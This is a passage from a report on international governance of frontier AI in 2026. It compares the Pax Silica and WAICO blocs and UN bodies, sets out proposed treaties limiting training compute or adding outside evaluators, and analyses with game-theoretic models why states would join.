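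It is not always clear which countries belong to Pax Silica. Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Singapore's choices, counts the Philippines as a member. But according to Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), the Philippines had not yet signed the group's framework agreement in November, though the country's investment board expected it to sign before the end of the year.

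The group works through political declarations. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed the San Francisco Declaration (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They declared a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover pro-innovation policies, AI use in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure supply chain hubs, and security and resilience.

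Members of Pax Silica hope to receive investment, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain for American AI. The Philippines has offered a 1,620-hectare site at New Clark City for an electronics hub, which would be the first that members develop. The founding declaration also commits members to "jointly export AI stacks", which means selling chips, networks and models to other countries as a package. In return, members are expected to help stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to help enforce one another's controls. These expectations are political and carry no legal penalty, although a member that ignored them could lose Washington's goodwill.

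These commitments neither require developers to test models nor limit the size of training runs. The proposed group on security and resilience could take up AI safety, but the declaration is about protecting technology from outsiders. A company in a member country could train a dangerous model without breaching anything its government has signed.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports three of those signatures, by Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. One more country had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country.

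WAICO is legally more substantial than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains. Any state may join, whatever its political system.

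A country that signs the agreement must still ratify or accept it. In early November, China became the first country to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to the decree.

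WAICO offers its members training, joint research, help finding AI suppliers, and support for open-source models. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The offer meets a real demand, because a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of the seven main AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Members have very few obligations so far. A commentary in Daily Sabah noted that when the agreement was signed, WAICO had no way of raising a budget, no defined list of projects and no binding standards.

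WAICO does not regulate frontier training either. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional body for communications in the former Soviet states. A standard can spread without legal force if Chinese suppliers build it into cheap products, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. But influence over how countries such as Zambia use models would not give WAICO control over how developers such as Alibaba train them.

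China's wider doctrine could also make such control harder to add. In a July 2026 position paper for the UN, Beijing wrote that all countries have the right "to independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). A state that took this literally could refuse an outside limit on training or a foreign inspector in its data centres. China could still consent to either in a treaty, since consent is itself an exercise of sovereignty.

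China is in WAICO, while the United States and Britain are in Pax Silica. No state that hosts a major developer belongs to both groups, so even if each group adopted strict rules, the United States and China would have commitments only to their own partners, not to each other. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, offered one way around this shortly before the Shenzhen meeting when he invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

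### Kazakhstan, Singapore and the demand to choose

Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. The country's critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres make it useful to both powers. Its government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving the chipmaker Nvidia, and local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that her country does not want a "binary choice" but is in a very precarious position.

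Nothing formally prevents a country from joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. A Daily Sabah commentary argued in July that states need not choose, because Pax Silica covers minerals, energy and chips while WAICO covers norms. A country can sell minerals to one side and buy software from the other. Pakistan, a WAICO founder, has a $500 million rare-earth partnership with the United States. Kenya, another founder, holds a strategic dialogue on AI with Washington and hosts a data centre project involving Microsoft, while Huawei helps train its officials.

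The American government does not accept this argument. Stanciuc reported that in August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Thirty-five countries had signed a joint statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in June, so they may be the intended recipients. Sun Media, citing Reuters, described a warning to more than a dozen countries that joining the Chinese framework would exclude them from Pax Silica. It is not publicly clear whether Washington sent the letter.

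The State Department has since made the same demand publicly, saying that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence". WAICO has so far required little more than a signature from its members, which may not count as substantive engagement. Washington could therefore tolerate Kazakhstan's membership until the organisation adopts standards or begins projects in Kazakhstan.

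In October, The Korea Times still described Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most other Pax Silica members, so this is weak evidence that Washington has punished it.

Singapore has moved more slowly. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development, told parliament in September that the country had been invited to join WAICO and would weigh the invitation alongside its other partnerships, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Analysts quoted by Sun Media warned that joining could bring American restrictions on technology. Singapore was still considering the invitation in October, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, and has not announced a decision on WAICO. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no common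 position for Singapore to follow, though seven of its members have signed the WAICO agreement.

If the American demand works, fewer countries will have a say in both groups. That may help Washington protect its supply chains, but a joint agreement on frontier AI would need to bring the members of both groups together.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership of any forum on AI but so far the least power over developers. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution, published in Russian as *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's risks and benefits in annual reports, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments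 and others exchange views. Neither body deals with military AI or can impose duties on a state or a company.

The United States did not block the resolution, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, who were approved by 117 votes to 2. In September Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The panel could still give both powers a risk assessment that neither had written alone. An agreement on limits would need much more, including a US government willing to negotiate them.

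### What the governments want

Trump's main reason for opposing rules is the race with China. He has said repeatedly that whoever leads in AI wins, and in September he called the campaign to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. His adviser David Sacks argues instead that China has already rejected a slowdown and that the United States could not verify a Chinese promise anyway. Better verification would answer part of Sacks's objection, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the United States should race whatever China does.

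The same administration has nevertheless opened talks with Beijing. Bessent said in May that it could do so "because we are in the lead". A notification channel fits this position because it would reduce the risk of misunderstanding without slowing any American company.

Other American sceptics doubt China's motives more than the value of safety rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, says that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He cites the Biden-era dialogue, where he says American experts came to discuss safety but their Chinese counterparts concentrated on export controls. He concludes that China's first priority is to catch up. He would still allow talks, as long as they dealt narrowly with safety and the United States kept its chip controls.

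McGuire's account carries weight because he worked on the policy, but it comes from one side, and Chinese officials may have behaved as he describes because they regard chips and safety as a single subject. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the computing power needed to build frontier models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. A fairer test of China's good faith would be whether it accepts a small measure, such as incident notification, without a concession on chips. The delay in starting the notification channel does not show whether China would do so, because neither government has explained the delay.

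Beijing's 2025 plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), calls AI "an international public good", meaning that its benefits should reach every country. On this view, American chip controls and closed coalitions are the main obstacles to cooperation. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, the foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. China has an obvious commercial interest in this position, since its companies need the chips and compete by offering cheap open models.

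But Chinese officials also seem to fear the technology itself. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that American models could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on China's critical infrastructure. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said that week that the need for cooperation was growing. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Congress has not yet passed a law that could meet this condition.

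The countries between the two powers have the more practical aim of getting technology they cannot build themselves on the best terms available. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, says her country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Singapore's government worries that incompatible standards would burden its companies. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks WAICO, if it proves independent, could give Singapore more say over those standards. Even close American partners mix suppliers. A Japanese academic told The Korea Times that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses. Saudi Arabia buys advanced chips from Nvidia, while the Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model.

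Many of these governments suspect that safety rules could become a way to keep technology from them. Pakistan's representative told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A treaty that limited frontier training would have little direct effect on Pakistan, because no Pakistani company can train frontier models, but one that also restricted open models could deprive the country of tools it already uses.

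These countries matter to a treaty on frontier training mainly as sites for data centers. Kazakhstan's planned "data center valley", for example, could attract developers facing strict limits at home unless the Kazakh government agrees to enforce the same limits.

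## What would the proposed agreements require, and of whom?

The most detailed proposals for limiting frontier AI come from researchers and, since September 2026, from the head of one developer. They differ first in what triggers restrictions. One would ban any training run above a set size, while another would allow large runs until a test goes badly. Others would control who can buy AI chips or place outside observers inside AI companies.

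### A ban above a fixed amount of compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets cautious limits on compute:

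- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must first hand over their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members must ban training, apart from authorised exceptions for purposes such as medicine or safety testing.
- Models that predate the treaty may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

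These limits are well below current practice. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and training Kimi K2 Thinking later took about four times that much compute. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

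To make the limits enforceable, each member would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared sites open to inspectors. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is based on the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them at half capacity would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models on them. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

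A compute limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

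The research ban is the part of the draft most open to objection. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but reply that without one, better algorithms alone would keep making AI more capable. They think members could enforce the ban because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. That argument is more convincing for large projects than for small ones because, as they acknowledge, an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which foreign intelligence services could easily miss.

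A second objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for repression. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. This argument assumes that superintelligence is both close and controllable.

The draft restricts existing models much less. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up AI research much, so members could let them run. They warned that once models could do so, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, and that this might be impossible to verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. If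 he is right, the draft already needs the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

The United States and China would join first and form the treaty's Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other states could join later, but the council could amend the treaty without their votes. In return, their purchases of AI chips would normally be approved. States outside the treaty normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. If an outsider appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression. An outsider would not be bound by that promise and could still retaliate, even though the draft invokes the right of self-defence.

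MIRI's *Summary* argues that governments could reach such a treaty in stages, and that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a near miss. This is its reply to the most common objection, that no government wants such a treaty. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits while jointly testing ways to check compliance. The incident channel that Washington proposed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage.

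The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, also proposes starting with the two leading powers. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development, and each would verify the pause in the other's territory.

### Permission that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, which would let developers train large models unless testers found an unacceptable risk. The testers would be AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to evaluate models. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and would examine models above it at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings as well as their answers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the host state would have to halt development. Other auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. The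 treaty would ideally cover military projects too.

This design is less burdensome for developers than the MIRI draft because a model that passes can go ahead. Unlike some other proposals, it also does not reserve large training runs for a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would do so above 10²³ FLOP and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from the audits.

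Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues therefore call for several kinds of evidence. Institutes could require a safety case, in which the developer must argue from evidence that the risk stays below a set level, as operators do in other dangerous industries. The audits of security and management would catch some failures that model tests miss. Combining these kinds of evidence makes a false pass less likely. But research on evidence from inside models is still at an early stage, so a safety case for a very capable system would rest partly on the same unreliable tests.

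The treaty also faces a political problem, because institutes may get deep access only to models from their own country, and members would then have to accept each other's results. The United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's finding about Moonshot, and China would have to trust an American one about OpenAI. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the work. The treaty needs both countries as members, but the recommendations include no terms for states that join later, stay out or leave.

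### Observers inside the companies

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes to slow frontier AI development in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has no compute threshold and does not stop training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

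The first step is to place embedded evaluators from an independent organisation, such as the testing group METR, in every frontier company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An embedded evaluator could notice engineers skipping a safeguard on an ordinary working day, whereas a conventional audit usually examines what a company chooses to present at a fixed time.

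Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported the plan, but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. His version would not restrict internal deployment, even though Amodei's main worry is AI that speeds up its developer's own research.

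In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepts that some of this would need government help because of the competition law issues described earlier. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed. Until then, China would face more restrictions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models.

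Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei answers that governments should make embedded evaluators compulsory, but that laws take time and companies can set standards meanwhile. His answer addresses who should eventually write the rules better than it addresses the interim, when an evaluator could discover and report a broken promise but would have no authority to stop a training run.

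Another critic, thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the standard is too low, because even Anthropic's best practice is inadequate for superintelligence. thezvi adds that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by racing itself. In his November follow-up, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. The two disagree about whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe at all, and embedded evaluators could not settle that question in advance.

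Two critiques bear on the plan's treatment of China. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, written before the September plan, argues that risks as large as those Amodei describes need rules that extend beyond one group of democracies. It proposes a UN process on verification and a widely accepted body with authority to certify dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. In his third step, Amodei accepts the need for wider rules but sets no date for them and names no institution. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop alone, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why Americans would control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work without losing the American lead, which assumes that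 the United States can give up part of its lead and still stay ahead.

### Control of chips and of the technology itself

In 2024, Belfield proposed four institutions that could grow out of existing ones. The first is national regulation of training runs above a threshold, which was 10²⁶ FLOP at the time. Governments would raise the threshold over time so that it covered only the largest models. At first, a developer would notify its government of a planned run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval both to start training and to release the model.

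An International AI Agency would then make national rules consistent and check that members applied them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. It would inspect companies and data centres directly, unlike schemes that certify whole states. Like the IAEA, it would also help members share in the technology's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by barring exports of the most advanced AI chips to states the agency had not found compliant. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models with companies in a public-private partnership, at heavily secured sites.

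Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. The chips agreement would need only a few founding members, because the most important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other states could join later by meeting the agency's standards, and those that stayed out could not import the best chips in large numbers. Belfield argues that they could not get around this by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years.

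Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have argued that states do not agree on the danger, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the danger and that most assessments rate the IAEA a success. He also points out that training a model takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find, even though the finished model is easy to copy. This answers the objection about inspection for training, but not for models with open weights.

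He also considers the complaint that the chips agreement would antagonise China. He answers that American export controls already deny China the best chips, and the agreement would at least offer a way to get them back. That offer is worth something only if China can join the agency that decides who is compliant, because Beijing is unlikely to regard a body of American allies as a neutral judge.

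Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argue from the history of weapons that only one kind of multilateral arrangement has a strong record with powerful military technologies: one that stops the technology from spreading and sets agreed norms for its use. Their version for AI, "non-proliferation+", would cover both development and use. Countries that already had advanced AI would keep it under agreed restraints and prevent others from acquiring it. As with nuclear weapons, countries that joined later would give up the technology in exchange for some benefit, and countries outside the agreement would find it hard to obtain.

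The obvious weakness of non-proliferation is inequality. Pakistan's warning at the Security Council against safety rules that deny technology applies directly to this approach. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager defend it by arguing that the alternatives fail: companies break their own norms when doing so is profitable enough, and national standards fail when states are racing each other. Their comparison supports non-proliferation as a starting point, but the nuclear precedent involves a technology that needs rare material, whereas a country can acquire an open-weight model by downloading it.

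### How an agreement would start and end

A treaty's entry-into-force clause determines which states, or how many, must ratify it before it binds anyone. Scher and colleagues count several deadlines from the day their treaty enters into force, but no article sets that day. The conditional treaty doesn't settle this either.

Older treaties show why the rule for entry into force matters. If a frontier treaty required only a set number of ratifications, such as the Council of Europe convention's five, it could take effect without the United States or China. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China are among those that have not ratified it, so it has never entered into force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others, and took effect in 1970, less than two years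 after it opened for signature. But China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. A frontier treaty that named only the United States and China would avoid most of this delay, but either country could block it.

An agreement also raises the question of when to lift its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that lists conditions for ending the whole treaty. He then graded possible conditions for an AI treaty on four criteria. In order of importance, these are whether the condition tracks the real risk, whether it leaves states enough freedom, whether everyone can tell that members have met it, and whether it has worked before.

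No option does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the interval preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but experts disagree on how to measure it. A period without AI accidents would be easier to observe, but the accident record under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without those limits, and someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. A single global AI project could balance safety against speed, but states would have to create a body that might become more powerful than they are.

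Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. He gives no rule for what happens if they deadlock over that choice, and a state that wanted to race would have good reason to cause a deadlock. Five years is also a long time to keep the limit fixed, because Finke assumes that algorithms would keep improving under the treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would end up allowing what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP allows today.

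The proposals differ sharply on early withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, he would include no withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left. This would make sense for a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to give up its data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. They suggest stronger measures that members could add, such as switches that would let each power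 shut down the other's chips. The conditional treaty has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention its members could leave lawfully only if all agreed, if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, if the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, or in a few exceptional cases.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the five designs with the fullest terms.

| Design | What sets off the rule | What it governs | First members | Later members | Outsiders |
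|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Training above 10²² FLOP (permission) or 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) | Training, research and chips; existing models may run | United States and China | Any state, without a vote on amendments | No AI chips; sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a threshold that safety institutes set; a halt if they find unacceptable risk | Development, including military projects | Must include the United States and China | No terms | No terms |
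| Three-step pacing plan | Being a frontier company | Training and safety practices, including internal use | Anthropic, then companies in democracies | Authoritarian states, by negotiation | Chip limits and protection against copying, for China |
| Agency and chips agreement | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Training and release | United States and allies | States that meet the agency's standards | No large purchases of the best chips |
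| Non-proliferation+ | Spread or forbidden use of advanced AI | Development and use | States that already have the technology | States that give it up | Denial of the technology |

### One Chinese model and one American model

Suppose Moonshot is about to publish the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Suppose also that an American developer has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, and uses it only for its own AI research.

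The superintelligence ban would have prohibited both training runs if they began after the treaty took effect. If Moonshot had finished its run before then, it could still publish the weights. Anyone could then run the model, but members would have to prevent further training above 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used in the original run. Under the conditional treaty, the result depends on the compute threshold, which nobody has chosen. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Chinese testers would examine the model during training and could stop the run before there were finished weights to publish, but at 10²⁵ the model would be exempt from their testing.

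Belfield's threshold is higher still, so Moonshot could publish without review even if China belonged to the agency. The chips agreement might have left Moonshot with less hardware, but Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much a developer can do with a modest amount. Amodei's first two steps would not apply to a Chinese company either. Non-proliferation+ would treat publication as the kind of spread it is meant to prevent, but China would be in breach only if it had joined. Plan A's pause would halt work on Moonshot's next model but would not recall any copies of this one.

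The American model is large enough to cross every proposed compute threshold, but its developer never releases it. Under Belfield's proposal, regulators would assess the training run in advance, but the tests required before release would never take place. Under the conditional treaty, testers would have examined the model during development, but the recommendations provide for no further check once staff are using it. If the model predated the superintelligence ban, the developer could keep running it at a monitored site but could not use it to invent better training methods. To enforce that restriction, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run.

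An embedded evaluator would be well placed to find out whether a model was redesigning its own successor without adequate safeguards, because people with an employee's access can see what colleagues ask a model to do. Embedding evaluators is also the only one of these checks that a developer has begun to adopt. Amodei's first step would let the evaluator report such a finding, but the company would still decide whether to continue.

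## Why would a state join instead of leaving restraint to others?

Nobody can force the United States or China into an agreement on frontier AI, so each will join only if it expects to do better inside than outside. Environmental economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, because cutting cross-border pollution, like restraint on AI, is a public good. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries are involved.

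A self-enforcing agreement is one that each member prefers to keep and no outsider prefers to join. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that a state can free ride either by staying out or by joining and then breaking the rules. Membership models address staying out and assume that members comply.

### Ten equal states

A simplified version of Barrett's model has ten equal states. A state that restrains its developers loses 5, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state would do this alone, because it would lose 5 and gain only 2. The states first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then restrain their developers if doing so makes them better off as a group, while the outsiders keep racing. If all *k* members do so, each member gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*.

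| Members showing restraint | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

A treaty with only two members would not lead to restraint, because each member would lose 1 by restraining itself. Three is the smallest group that gains from restraint, and a treaty of three is stable. If one state left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 1.

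A fourth state has no such reason to stay. It gets 3 in a treaty of four but 6 if it leaves, because the other three still gain from restraint and so maintain it. The treaty therefore ends up with three members and a total gain of 45, compared with 150 under full cooperation.

The members of a ten-state treaty could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone left. A state that believed the threat would stay, because leaving would cut its payoff from 15 to 0. But the nine remaining members would get 13 each if they continued their restraint and nothing if they carried out the threat, so nobody should believe it. In some economists' models, a treaty does collapse when members leave, and a treaty of all countries can then be stable. Finus objects that these models do little to explain why global cooperation is so hard in practice.

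Larger treaties can be stable when there is less to gain. If each act of restraint gave every state only 0.6, a group would gain from restraint only if it had at least nine members. Nine states would join, because any departure would end the treaty. The total gain would be 9, compared with 45 for the treaty of three. A treaty may therefore have many members only because it achieves little.

### Two states

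The result is better when only two states matter. Suppose that a state still loses 5 by restraining its developers, but its restraint gives each of the two states 3. A state that does this alone has a net loss of 2, and if both do it, each gains 1. If either left the treaty, the other would stop restraining its developers too, so the state that left would have no restraint to benefit from and both would get 0. Both therefore join, and their total gain of 2 is the most they could achieve.

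In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, by contrast, each state did better by racing, whatever the other did. Barrett's treaty removes that advantage because a state leaves it openly, and the other responds before the leaver can benefit. A state that raced in secret while pretending to stay would get 3 instead of 1 until the other found out.

Even with two states, a treaty may never form. If each expects the other to stay out, neither gains by joining, so having no treaty is also stable. A third state could also free ride. If France were the equal of the United States and China, its payoff would be 6 if it stayed outside their treaty and 4 if it joined. This incentive to stay out matters little while French developers are well behind, but it could undo the treaty if one of them caught up.

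### How well the model fits frontier AI

The assumption that only a few states are involved fits frontier AI well, because the United States and China host nine of the ten developers listed earlier. The assumption that states are equal fits less well. Suppose that the United States loses 7 by showing restraint and China loses 4, and that each country's restraint gives both countries 3. If both show restraint, China has a net gain of 2 but the United States has a net loss of 1. The United States would refuse, even though the two countries together would gain 1. It is unclear which country has more to lose, because the United States would give up some of its lead while China would give up its chance to catch up.

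Finus also notes that almost all these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. This leaves out the developers, who would bear much of the cost of restraint and can lobby against it.

#### Beliefs about risk

How much a state gains from restraint depends on how dangerous the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race, and if it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

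In this model, joint restraint is worth more to the companies than joint racing when

annual risk of disaster > (1 − *g*) × annual profit growth from racing together

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development. If racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moved at half the top speed, restraint would be better once the risk exceeded about 10% a year. That figure is high partly because the companies count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would choose restraint at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the United States and China as well as to companies.

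They also find that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but that racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can. Restraint is harder when companies can hide progress by keeping new capabilities internal for longer, because one of them can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins is another obstacle. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports experiments in which groups must contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Together with earlier work, the results suggest that a danger line prompts collective action only if people know where it is to within roughly 10% to 30%. Groups did not play safe even when a warning narrowed the range. Knowledge of where AI becomes dangerous is far less precise. xAI has already released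 a model trained with perhaps 500 times the compute that the proposed superintelligence ban would allow.

#### The prize for winning

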